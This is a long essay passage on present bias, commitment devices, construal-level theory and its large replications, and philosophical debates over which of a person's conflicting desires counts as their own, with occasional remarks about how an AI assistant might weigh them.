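The 80 people in the main analysis gave themselves an average of 26.6 tasks for week 2 in advance, then cut this to 24.1 when the week came. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β at 0.89 for work, and at 0.97 when people divided cash payments between dates. A person's β for work did not predict their β for money. When the day came, 29% of people brought work forward instead of putting it off.

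*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) covers 220 estimates from 28 articles on experiments in which people divided a budget between dates in this way. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied a great deal, mainly with the type of reward, money or something else. Imai and colleagues also found signs that researchers reported present bias somewhat selectively, and correcting for this weakened the difference between money and other rewards.

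The size of β for work is still uncertain. Strack and Taubinsky constructed a hypothetical data set much like the Berkeley one, in which people plan to do half the work early and then do 45% on average. The same data gave a β anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what they assumed people learned between the two choices and how sharply the burden of work rises as people do more of it. They propose measuring choices against something whose value stays fixed, such as money in the distant future.

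In a three-day online experiment, Cerrone and colleagues (2026) offered people various wages for transcription. People chose about 14% more tasks for future days than for the same day. Estimates of β, where 1 means no present bias, ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 for work and were close to 1 for money. When asked to predict their own choices, people foresaw about three-quarters of the gap between future-day and same-day choices, which puts them between naive (foreseeing none of it) and sophisticated (foreseeing all of it).

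The Berkeley figure may understate present bias for another reason. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain. In most of these experiments, any one choice has only a small chance of being carried out. Everyday temptations usually have certain consequences, as when a viewer presses "next episode" and it plays.

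### Social media

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users to look for self-control problems. Some could set daily limits on their own future use of social media and similar apps, with no reward for doing so. Over 12 weeks, this group used the apps for about 22 minutes a day less than the others (roughly 16%). People with stable preferences would have little reason to set limits that later got in their way.

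Another group was paid to cut down temporarily, and they were still using their phones less after the payments stopped. Social media use is therefore partly a habit, because using it today makes people want to use it more tomorrow. Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction allows for habits without inner conflict, but it does not explain why people set limits on their own use. Allcott and colleagues combined both results in a model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which would be about 37 minutes a day for someone who scrolls for two hours. This estimate depends on the model, especially how it separates temptation from habit, whereas the experiment directly measured the fall in use among people who could set limits.

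### Paying to have fewer options

Someone whose ranking of options stays the same over time has no reason to remove an option from their own future. Removing one they would not have chosen gains them nothing, and they may need it if circumstances change. But someone who knows they have present bias might pay to remove an option that they expect to tempt them. Economists have therefore treated demand for commitment, meaning any arrangement that restricts or penalises one's own later choices, as evidence that people's present and later preferences conflict and that they know it.

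In the classic field study, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 of its clients an account that locked savings away until a date or an amount the client had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, yet 202 people (28%) opened one. After a year, the savings of everyone offered the account, including those who refused it, had grown by 81 percentage points more than a control group's. Women who had seemed more patient about distant payments than about immediate ones in an earlier survey were more likely to accept.

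That last result links commitment to present bias, but the survey was a noisy measure. As Augenblick and colleagues point out, about 47% of the clients answered its hypothetical questions inconsistently, and only around 60% of the inconsistencies were in the direction of present bias. A locked account also gives clients a good excuse to refuse relatives who ask for a loan, so some may have wanted protection from other people.

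Later in their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let participants choose whether their advance plans or their revised ones were more likely to count. When this was free, 59% favoured the advance plans. These people had changed their plans more than the rest, having earlier cut their immediate work by 3.6 tasks compared with 0.9. But when this commitment cost 25 cents, 91% turned it down. They either thought the conflict hardly worth 25 cents or, because the price list was a clumsy way to ask, simply chose the option that left them with more money.

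A larger study weakens this approach. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts that penalised them for missing a target and gave them no financial benefit for meeting it. Some targets were to go more often and others were to go less often. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, though hardly anyone can have a good reason to want both.

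People who find a contract hard to value will sometimes accept a bad one by mistake, or because they think they are supposed to. Two other results support this explanation. Accepting contracts had little connection with any measure of time inconsistency, and demand for the contracts fell when Carrera and colleagues made people more aware of their own inconsistency. Demand should have risen if it came from people who knew they were inconsistent and wanted to guard against temptation. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off overall.

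Even people with a self-control problem can choose the wrong commitment. John's *When Commitment Fails* describes a savings account in which low-income clients chose their own payment plan and their own penalty for missing payments. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. They may have expected to be tempted but underestimated how strongly, and so chosen penalties too small to keep them saving.

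A single "yes" to an unfamiliar commitment contract is therefore poor evidence of conflict. The phone limits are more convincing evidence because people lived with them for weeks, could see how they worked, and could change them.

### Why natural selection might favour impatience

An animal that waits for a reward may lose it to a rival or die before it comes. If the chance of loss is a constant λ per day, the animal will get a reward D days away with probability e^(−λD), and an animal that allows for this will discount exponentially.

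The biologist Peter Sozou (1998) asked what should happen if the animal does not know λ. Suppose that high values of λ are less likely than low ones, following an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging over all the possibilities gives

∫ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λD) dλ = 1 / (1 + kD),

with λ running from zero to infinity, and this is exactly the hyperbolic formula. A simpler case shows why the curve levels off. Imagine that half of all places are perfectly safe and that in the other half a reward has a 50% chance of disappearing each day. Overall, 75% of rewards survive the first day and 62.5% survive two, so the first day of waiting costs 25% and the second only about 17%. Most of the rewards that were going to disappear have already done so.

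Sozou's argument explains the discount curve better than it explains why choices reverse. An animal that had watched a reward survive for a month would conclude that the place was probably safe and become more willing to wait another day, so it would keep to its plan. It would reverse its choice only if it applied the same steep curve afresh each time, regardless of what it had seen.

Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin (2005) suggested a different kind of uncertainty, in which rewards sometimes arrive early. In an invented example, an animal can wait at one of two bushes. The first should have 10 units of fruit in 10 days, and the second should have 12 units in 13 days. Each day of waiting reduces a meal's value by 10%, and each bush has a 20% chance per day of ripening early. At the start, waiting for the larger crop is worth 7.8 and waiting for the smaller one is worth 6.6, because either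 could well ripen early, and the animal would then get the larger crop without the full wait. If neither has ripened by day 10, the smaller crop is ready to eat and worth 10, while the larger is worth only 9.3, so the animal should switch to the smaller one.

Every choice this animal makes is correct, and without the chance of early ripening it would have preferred the smaller crop all along. Dasgupta and Maskin propose that natural selection built such switching into people's preferences, and that people still switch when the dates are fixed and switching is a mistake. This is plausible, but both theories show only that selection could have produced steep impatience for nearby rewards. Neither comes with evidence that our ancestors faced the sort of uncertainty it requires.

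### When delays are hard to evaluate

Some of the curve may have nothing to do with wanting things sooner. Suppose a person's true discount rate is a constant 4% a month. To them, $100 in one month is worth $96, and $100 in seven years is worth about $3. They find the seven-year value hard to work out and, being unsure, move every answer halfway towards $50. They then report $73 and about $27. An economist would calculate from these answers that they discount at 27% a month over the first month and at less than 2% a month over seven years, and would call them a hyperbolic discounter.

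In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested this with a version of the mirrors that Oprea used for lotteries. Instead of "$50 in 12 months", people valued "$50 shrunk 12 times", by 4% each time. The money was paid immediately, so impatience could not affect their answers. Their answers still followed the familiar curve. With real delays, the annual discount rate implied by people's answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year, compared with 4.8 in the mirrors. The standard method of estimating β from the shape of the curve gave 0.85 for the mirrors, although the true value had to be 1.

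A confused minority may have distorted these averages, as critics said of the lottery experiment, but that would partly support the claim that mistakes produce the curve. More importantly, there is good evidence that the same mistakes occur when the delays are real. A person's answers on the mirrors predicted their answers about real delays, with a correlation of 0.34. People who were sure of their answers discounted almost exponentially. When Enke and colleagues wrote the amounts or dates as sums to work out and set a time limit, the curve became steeper at the start and flatter later.

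One part of the pattern remained when Enke and colleagues compared choices between an immediate and a later payment with choices in which both payments were four to six months further off. The wait between payments was equally long in each pair, so difficulty in judging it should have made no difference. With real delays, pushing both payments back made people more patient, lowering the implied annual discount rate by about 4 percentage points. In the mirrors, which had no real delays, it had the opposite effect. The increase in patience with real delays is what present bias would produce, but it is much smaller than the curve had suggested.

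Even this result comes from questions that people answered on one occasion, so it does not prove that anyone would go back on a plan. A person's tastes can also change from one date to another for reasons unrelated to how close the reward is. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, therefore ran experiments that measured reversals within one occasion's answers separately from departures from an earlier plan.

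### How much conflict remains

The size of β determines which choices can reverse. Leaving aside any other discounting, a person who plans to take a later reward L over an earlier reward S will switch to S when it is available immediately only if β·L is less than S. This means L must be better than S by less than 1/β − 1. That limit is 3% when β is 0.97 (the Berkeley figure for money), 12% when β is 0.89, and 43% when β is 0.7.

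Little conflict remains for money once researchers pay reliably and allow for mistakes, but some remains for work, food and phones, probably with an average β between 0.7 and 0.9. That range is less certain than it looks because it relies mostly on the work experiments. The average also obscures the many people who show no present bias or the opposite bias.

A bias that reverses only close decisions can still take up a lot of someone's day. A person decides whether to keep scrolling dozens of times a day, and usually little depends on the choice, which may be how a modest β and an estimate of 31% of social media use can both be right. The midnight episode is also a close decision, because the viewer loses only forty minutes of sleep by watching it and faces the same choice again when it ends.

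## Near and far as two ways of thinking about what one wants

The late-night viewer may be comparing different things on Sunday and at midnight. The discounting models all assume that the two options stay the same, while present bias changes how much tomorrow's tiredness matters. But on Sunday, going to bed on time might mean looking after their health, and at midnight it might mean stopping halfway through a plot and getting up to brush their teeth. The viewer could want to look after their health and not want to get up, even though both describe the same act.

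A far desire is what a person wants when an outcome is distant or when they consider it in general terms. A near desire is what they want when the same kind of outcome is immediate and concrete.

### Construal-level theory

In *Temporal Construal* (2003), the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman explain the difference by construal level, which is how abstractly or concretely a person represents an event. In their account, an abstract representation keeps the few features that give an event its meaning, and a concrete one includes incidental details. For example, changing a lecture's subject changes the lecture much more than moving it to another room, so an abstract representation keeps the subject and leaves out the room.

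The theory's central claim is that distance makes people think more abstractly. The 2003 article is mainly about distance in time, but the theory also covers space, social relations and likelihood. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) treats all four as distances from the same point, the self in the here and now. A stranger's wedding, a wedding abroad and a wedding that will probably never happen should all seem more abstract than a friend's wedding down the road tomorrow.

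Thinking abstractly affects people's choices because it makes them focus more on why they would do something than on how. Trope and Liberman call the value of an action's end state its desirability, and how easy or hard that state is to reach its feasibility. For a job application, desirability is how good the job would be, and feasibility is how much time and effort it would take to get an offer. People can therefore be expected to give more weight to desirability, and less to feasibility, the further away an event is.

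Trope and Liberman suggest that this begins as a sensible habit. People usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, and they can often put off thinking about the details until then. The habit persists even when they already have the details and can't change their decision later.

In 1998 they tested the theory on students at Tel Aviv University, who had to choose two assignments for a psychology course. Each assignment was either easy, with readings in Hebrew, or hard, with readings in English, and its topic was either interesting, such as romantic love, or dull, such as the history of social psychology. Students would receive one assignment immediately and the other nine weeks later, with a week to finish each. They were willing to accept a duller topic to make the immediate assignment easier, but harder readings to make the later one more interesting.

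### How construal differs from discounting

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the hard assignment scores 8 for desirability and 3 for feasibility, and the easy one scores 4 and 8. A student values each at

w × desirability + (1 − w) × feasibility,

where w rises with distance. If w is 0.4 for an assignment that starts today, the easy one wins by 6.4 to 5.0. If w is 0.7 for one that starts in nine weeks, the hard one wins by 6.5 to 5.2. Discounting would instead multiply both of today's values by the same number, say a half, and the easy assignment would still win, by 3.2 to 2.5. Nor could discounting make the hard assignment more attractive with distance, as happens here.

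The Tel Aviv experiment does not fully rule out present bias, because the effort falls within the week and some of the benefit of an interesting topic may come later. Trope and Liberman's experiment with short student films separates the two explanations better. People considered films that other students had described as funny but uninformative, or as informative but not funny. Some wanted to learn about a topic, and others wanted to get into a good mood. People enjoy a funny film immediately but use what they learn later, so under present bias a delay should make the informative film more attractive whatever their goal. This happened only among people who wanted to learn, while a delay made the funny film more attractive to those who wanted to cheer themselves up.

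An experiment on gambling is harder to interpret. People bid for gambles that they would play either that day or two months later. Some gambles had the same average payout. For example, a 90% chance of about $4.44 and a 10% chance of $40 are both worth $4 on average. Among these, people bid most for likely small prizes when they would play that day, and for unlikely large ones when they would play two months later. Trope and Liberman treat the prize as the desirability of a gamble and the odds as its feasibility. But people also tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones, which could produce the same reversal without any change in how they think about the gambles.

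The most important finding for coherence is that people seem to make fewer trade-offs when they plan their time far in advance. People were asked how many hours they would spend on activities such as studying, watching television and paid work. They planned a total of 67.5 hours for the following week and 81.5 hours for a week a year away. For the following week, people who planned more academic work planned less of everything else, with a correlation of −0.42. For the distant week, the correlation was 0.09, so the activities hardly seemed to compete. Each group had only about 65 people, but the result suggests that some far desires don't rank the options. Someone who wants more study, more television and more paid work next year has not said which they would give up, and an assistant would need to know that to plan even one evening.

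What people want in the far future can look simpler than what they want soon. When people rated their interest in 25 everyday activities, researchers needed one more underlying factor to explain the ratings for the next day than to explain the ratings for several months later equally well. A single utility function might therefore fit far desires better, partly because people had left out the complications when imagining the far future.

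### Ideals that other people can hear

The economist Robin Hanson has used this research to explain hypocrisy. The Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, describes near and far thinking as two clusters of ideas, with the ideas in each cluster bringing one another to mind. Near thinking links the here and now with concrete details, close friends and safe, feasible acts. Far thinking links other times and places with core features, symbolic concerns, confident predictions and acts that are desirable but risky.

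In a 2009 blog post, *A Tale of Two Tradeoffs*, Hanson proposed a reason why people have both ways of thinking. A person's thoughts have to produce good decisions, but they also affect what other people think of that person. A separate mind for each purpose would take too many resources, so one mind has to compromise. It does best to favour accuracy when a decision depends on the thought, and appearances when the thought has little other effect. Distance is a rough guide to which matters more. The viewer's opinion about how they should live next year requires nothing of them tonight, but friends may hear it and judge them by it. Natural selection could therefore have shaped far thinking to present good ideals to others and near thinking to guide action.

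This goes well beyond Trope and Liberman's explanation, which needs no audience. It is closer to Kurzban's comparison of the conscious self to a press secretary, who can defend a policy more convincingly by not knowing the awkward facts. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers similarly proposed in 2011 that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes their own flattering story avoids the problems of a knowing liar, who may look nervous, has to keep track of two stories, and can expect more blame if caught. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, a person who overstates how much they care about exercise may be sincere, so urging them to be honest will not help.

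There is good evidence that people come to believe what they have a reason to argue. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign each team a side at random. Debaters became more confident in their own side and shifted their beliefs about the facts towards it, and much larger rewards for accuracy did not remove the effect. But the study does not show that this self-persuasion increases when people think about distant events.

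Evidence on moral judgement bears more directly on that. If far thinking is for show, people should apply stricter standards to distant acts. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judged distant wrongs more harshly and distant good deeds more favourably, but Gong and Medin reached the opposite conclusion in 2012. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* describes four larger studies designed to resolve the disagreement, which found no systematic effect of distance in time but an effect of social distance consistent with the 2008 result.

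If Hanson is right, a far desire may be no more authentic than a near one. A wish that existed mainly to impress people would also be formed calmly and shared happily, so those features of Sunday's wish for sleep don't show that it is what the viewer really wants. The midnight desire is not automatically the real one either, since it may depend on details as trivial as how cold the bathroom is.

The argument also doesn't show that far desires are fake. A person may first have learned to value generosity because it earned praise, and still value it when nobody is watching. People also give things up for their far desires. The Philippine bank clients locked away their own savings, and American smartphone users limited their own time on social media. Few other people would see these choices, so they are unlikely to be just for display.

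### What larger experiments found

Researchers have published hundreds of experiments on construal-level theory, and a 2015 meta-analysis by Soderberg and colleagues found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction. But the experiments were mostly small, with a median of 70 participants.

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger test, on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. It is a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before the 78 participating laboratories collected data. Participants chose between two descriptions of each everyday activity on a list. For locking a door, the concrete description was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house". The researchers repeated earlier experiments on time and space. They found no suitable experiments to repeat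 for likelihood and social distance, so they adapted the same method to test those.

| Distance | What people imagined | Original effect | New effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | Doing them in a new home nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend to move, with a 95% or a 5% chance that the move would happen | – | 0.03 |
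| Social relation | Someone similar or dissimilar to them doing the activities | – | −0.27 |

The effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that distance made people's answers more abstract, as the theory predicts. If the original effect of time were correct, there would be about a 74% chance that a random person thinking about next year would give more abstract answers than a random person thinking about tomorrow. With the new estimate, that falls to 52%. On average, people chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow. The original experiment on time had only 32 participants.

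The effects of space and likelihood were too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of social distance was the opposite of the one predicted, but this was probably an artefact of the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions tended to sound more positive than the concrete ones, and people preferred positive descriptions of someone like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for how positive the descriptions sounded, the effect of social distance fell to 0.006 and the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12.

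More than a year before data collection began, Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) predicted that the effects would be below 0.2. An experiment would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of time as small as 0.08. None of the 100 earlier experiments that Calderon and colleagues checked had that chance.

One questionnaire could misrepresent a whole theory, so a separate audit of the literature is important. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, a 2025 SIPS conference presentation, reports an attempt to repeat 20 randomly selected studies with 2.5 times as many participants as the originals, 6,513 in total. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate. The average correlation was below 0.10, equivalent to roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

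### Objections to the replication

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply published in the same journal as Calderon and colleagues' report, argues that the project failed because of its methods. According to the reply, many participants were inattentive, some were not tested in their native language, and some translations changed the meaning of the materials. It also criticises the instructions meant to create distance as confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive the descriptions sounded.

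Inattention does not seem to explain much. In the experiment on time, 21.5% of participants could not correctly say when they had been asked to imagine the activities happening. Excluding them left the estimate at 0.08, although the margin of error then just included zero. The effects did not vary detectably between countries or languages. This is some evidence against the complaint about translations, but such comparisons would not reveal a problem that affected non-native speakers everywhere.

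It is harder to tell whether the instructions were too weak. People rated "next year" as about one standard deviation more distant than "tomorrow", and laboratories where such differences were larger did not find larger effects on abstraction. But as the reply points out, each participant rated instructions from an experiment they had not taken part in, so the ratings show that the wording suggested distance but don't show whether people kept that distance in mind while they answered. The questionnaire can detect a change in thinking, because in an earlier test, telling people directly to think more abstractly moved their answers by 1.42 standard deviations.

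The reply also reanalyses some of the project's data and adds a new experiment, and both show an effect of time. Calderon and colleagues' main analysis also found a small effect of time in the predicted direction, so the disagreement is over its size. A new positive result for time does not show that all four distances work in the same way. Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, raises further doubts about the project's design and measures, and recommends that researchers revise the theory as evidence accumulates rather than declare it a success or failure.

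### Why people still fall short of their ideals

Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance makes people think abstractly. They did not test whether it shifts choices from feasibility to desirability, so the Tel Aviv students may really have preferred harder and more interesting work when it was nine weeks away, but abstraction is now a doubtful explanation. Suppose distance raises abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of abstraction shifts choices by half a standard deviation, which would be a strong link. Distance would then shift choices by only 0.04 standard deviations through abstraction. A larger shift would have to happen some other way, unless the questionnaire badly underestimates how much people's thinking changes.

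Hanson's theory loses some support too, because it relied on this research for the idea that near and far thinking are distinct modes. A simpler claim remains that does not depend on the two modes. People give up little by endorsing an ideal they won't have to act on for a long time, and they often gain approval for endorsing it.

The gap between ideals and actions is much better supported by evidence than any of these explanations. Most of the Amsterdam employees who had asked for fruit did not take it when the time came. Present bias probably accounts for part of such gaps, and the hours that people planned for a week a year away suggest that people also forget what they will have to give up for each ideal. A far desire that someone only states is therefore weak evidence of what they would choose. It is stronger evidence if they gave something up for it, as the Philippine savers did.

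## Which of two conflicting desires counts as the person's own

On Friday, a dieter plans to refuse cake at a party the next day. On Saturday, she eats a slice. Many people would say that she really wanted to keep to her diet.

Simon's family raised him to believe that he must marry within their religion, but he loves a woman from a different one. Whenever he is alone, he decides to leave her, and whenever he sees her, he stays. Many people would say that he really wants to stay. Yet his case resembles that of a dieter who decides to avoid cake and then eats it when it is served. In both cases, a desire formed calmly, in general terms and in advance gives way to another when the moment comes. Someone who would want an AI assistant to hide the cake from the dieter, but not to hide his girlfriend's messages from Simon, needs a reason that does not depend on which desire was formed in advance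 and which in the moment.

### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as the dieter's desire for cake, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. The dieter's wish that she didn't crave sugar is a second-order desire. Frankfurt was most interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

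Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who have the same craving. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to quit rather than on the craving. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. If a dieter is like the addict who wants to quit, the diet is her own aim and her craving for food gets in its way. A record of what she eats could not show this, because someone who didn't care whether she acted on appetite or concern for her health might eat exactly the same food.

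Simon wishes that he did not love his girlfriend and wants loyalty to his family to move him instead. On Frankfurt's account, his love is no more his own than the addict's craving. Such cases are probably common, because families and religions often teach people what to want as well as what to do. This teaching produces second-order desires, whereas someone can be hungry or in love without wanting to change any of their other desires. Giving priority to second-order desires will therefore tend to favour a strict upbringing over the feelings it condemns.

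Critics object that a second-order desire is still only a desire. Adding it to the conflict puts one more desire on the side against the near desire, but doesn't settle which side is the person's own. If the dieter's wish not to want cake has authority because it is about another desire, a third-order desire should have even more. Simon may well have one, such as a wish that he could stop disapproving of his own love, and he could have a fourth-order desire about that wish too. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing themselves decisively to one desire. But people also make firm commitments because they are frightened or tired of arguing, and firmness alone doesn't make a desire more truly their own.

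In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) relies instead on the difference between wanting something and judging it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet but see nothing good in it. More often, people see some good in what they want, but want it more than they value it. The dieter probably thinks the pleasure of cake is worth having but her health is worth more, so she values the diet most.

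One of Watson's examples resembles Simon's case. A man believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason at all to act on them. Watson contrasts him with a celibate who thinks that sex has some value but that abstinence makes for a better life. If Simon thinks the devil is behind his love, all his values support obeying his family. If he thinks that love and obedience are both good, he has two conflicting judgements, and the distinction between wanting and valuing gives no way to choose between them. However, Frankfurt and Watson were trying to explain when people act freely, not to tell a helper which desire to serve.

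The philosopher Adam Elga rejects the argument that Simon's ideal isn't his own because his family put it there, according to the blog Rationally Speaking (2013). Suppose an assassin has made you want to drink whatever glass of water is on your desk. You should think twice, but only because the water may be poisoned. Similarly, Simon has reason to reconsider if his ideal depends on a false claim, such as that mixed marriages always fail. Elga also thinks people should reconsider a preference if it conflicts with their other preferences and they ought to favour those, but whether Simon ought to do so is the original question. Disqualifying desires for their suspicious origins would also rule out too many, since the dieter may have got her ideal from magazines and her taste for sugar came from natural selection.

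### The long-run self

Economists who study present bias often settle such conflicts with the long-run criterion, which removes the extra weight people give to the present. Suppose the cake is worth 8 points of pleasure on Saturday and refusing it is worth 10 points of health later. If β, the weight on everything after the present, is 0.7, the dieter plans on Friday to refuse but eats the cake on Saturday, when refusing feels worth only 7. The long-run criterion sets β to 1, which makes refusing better for her, by 10 to 8. It always favours the preferences of the planner in Thaler and Shefrin's model.

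Nothing in her choices shows that β is a mistake. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Bernheim and Rangel describe two positions on this. One is that the advance choice is the better guide, because it does not trigger the processes that make people lose self-control. The other is that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too intellectually beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

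The essay *You are not too irrational to know your preferences* defends the near desire with a dialogue. Ash wants to stop for ice cream. Bryce objects that evolution made sugar and dairy attractive, that ice cream might shorten Ash's life, and that the money would do more good spent on malaria nets. Ash still wants it. The essay argues that preferences are experiences, not assertions that can be wrong. Even if that is true, the dieter's wish to be healthy is also an experience, so the argument supports both of her desires equally.

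Asking the dieter which of her choices should count is of limited help, because her answer may depend on when she is asked. On Friday, she would be as far from the cake as when she made her plan, and she might answer differently with the cake in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel point out that her answer is one more choice. Giving it priority would require another choice about which choices have priority, and so on without end, much like Frankfurt's series of desires.

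The same numbers fit Simon if an evening with his girlfriend is worth 8 and a clear conscience later is worth 10. By the long-run criterion, he should leave her. Economists using this model infer long-run values from the choices people make in advance, and Simon always chooses in advance to leave. To conclude that he should stay because love has long-run benefits too, they would have to decide what is good for him on some other basis. The long-run criterion is therefore a value judgement, and it seems obvious in the dieter's case mainly because most people already agree with her plan.

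### Counting only choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel's own proposal leaves such conflicts unresolved. They count option x as better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the timing, the wording of the question or the default option, which they call ancillary conditions. The dieter sometimes chooses cake over no cake and sometimes the reverse, so the two are unranked. But if she never takes a stale biscuit when she could have cake or nothing, both rank above the biscuit, and her host can rule it out.

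Treating "cake chosen on Friday" and "cake chosen on Saturday" as different things would avoid the conflict. Bernheim and Rangel reply that this would make the dieter's choices useless to anyone choosing for her, because "cake chosen by an assistant" would be a third thing.

With β at 0.7, the dieter's choice reverses between Friday and Saturday whenever refusing the cake is worth between 8 and about 11.4, so the two options go unranked. This range can be much wider when the benefit of refusing is further away. If β is 0.95, a much weaker bias, but the benefit arrives in 30 days, it would have to be worth more than 37 to rank above a cake worth 8 today.

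The benefit has to be so large because the rule covers every set of options that includes both the cake and the benefit. One such set might also offer a slightly smaller reward on each day in between. The dieter would take the reward on day 29 rather than wait for day 30, on day 28 rather than wait for day 29, and so on. Today, she would therefore expect to give in tomorrow and take a much smaller reward, so waiting is worth only 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of the full benefit. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that with numbers like these their ranking may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

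But Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking never contains a circle, and that it ranks more pairs than any other ranking that never overrules a person's choices. It also treats Simon and the dieter alike, because it leaves staying and leaving unranked too. This describes their choices accurately but doesn't help a host decide whether to serve the cake.

Bernheim and Rangel would resolve some of these conflicts by discarding choices in which people misunderstood their options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road, and who did not choose to walk into traffic. A dieter who thought the cake was sugar-free has made a similar mistake, and so has Simon if his family lied to him about his girlfriend. But many conflicts remain even when people understand their options.

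Another option is to count only decisions that people make all at once, and ignore those they make in stages. For ordinary budgets, the best plan is then whatever the person wants at the start, which is close to the long-run criterion if the first period is short. The start is special because the whole plan still lies ahead. Later, part of the plan is in the past, and nobody can observe how people would choose between different pasts. This gap in the evidence is no reason to think that the dieter has better judgement on Friday.

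### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" that steer people's choices without removing options, say that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that interferes with its decisions.

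They accept that some choices are mistakes. A household makes a mistake when it pays more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing, since price is an objective standard. Most goods have no such standard. In an experiment they discuss, students who already owned a mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

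"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" argues mainly through a thought experiment about a cafeteria. Joe takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. The paper then imagines SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still may not be able to rank them, because nobody has shown that there is a correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If he can't, he will feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and taking it would not be an error in reasoning. He could invent a ranking to make his choices consistent, but that would not reveal a preference that Joe had all along.

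Infante and colleagues also find no psychological evidence for the inner agent. Slow, reflective thinking, which an economist might identify with that agent, evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and may mostly assist it. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect reflective thinking to produce a complete and consistent ranking by itself.

The critique is most convincing when applied to "complete self-control". More self-control makes the dieter refuse the cake only if self-control means the ability to carry out Friday's plan. With Gandhi's self-control, Simon would leave his girlfriend. Anyone who corrects people's choices by appealing to complete self-control has already decided that plans count for more than impulses.

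Defenders of the approach have answered in different ways. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that the approach needs no inner agent if economists rely on structural rationality (roughly, whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how the person reasons). This removes the doubtful psychology, but the dieter could make her attitudes fit together by giving up either cake or her diet. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the critique's targets, regards preferences as evidence of well-being, not as what it consists of. On that view, economists correct preferences to get better evidence, and the question about Simon becomes which choice would make his life go better. That may be a more useful question, but asking it gives up the promise that people are the judges of their own welfare.

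Economists could also accept that people's true preferences depend on context and ask which parts of the context matter. The position of a cake on a counter probably doesn't matter, but the dieter may sincerely value eating cake with friends at a party and not value eating it alone. Infante and colleagues allow that a doctor could turn an unconscious patient's inconsistent survey answers into a consistent model to choose a treatment, as long as the doctor did not claim to have found the patient's hidden preferences.

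### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden proposed in 2004 that we instead value people's opportunities to choose, without asking how well their choices satisfy a ranking. A party with cake and fruit gives the dieter more opportunity than a party with only fruit, whatever she ends up eating. This opportunity criterion works well for Simon because it favours letting him stay or leave without punishment, and nobody has to decide whether his love or his religion is really his.

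Infante and colleagues say the appeal of such a criterion depends on whom economists are advising. A benevolent planner needs to know what is good for people. But citizens who think of public officials as their agents may want those officials to respect their choices, even if they know those choices are sometimes inconsistent. An AI assistant is arguably more like such an agent than a planner.

The criterion has more trouble with the dieter if she asks her host not to serve cake, because removing the cake takes away an opportunity. One could count the power to have it removed as an opportunity too, but if she uses that power on Friday she loses an option on Saturday, so the conflict returns. The Philippine savers wanted their accounts because they could not withdraw the money. The criterion also does not help with the layout of a cafeteria, where Joe's lunch depends on which food is at the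 front but his options are the same either way. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, finds Sugden's critique powerful but looks for another foundation for measuring welfare without paternalism.

### Does anyone have a "real" preference?

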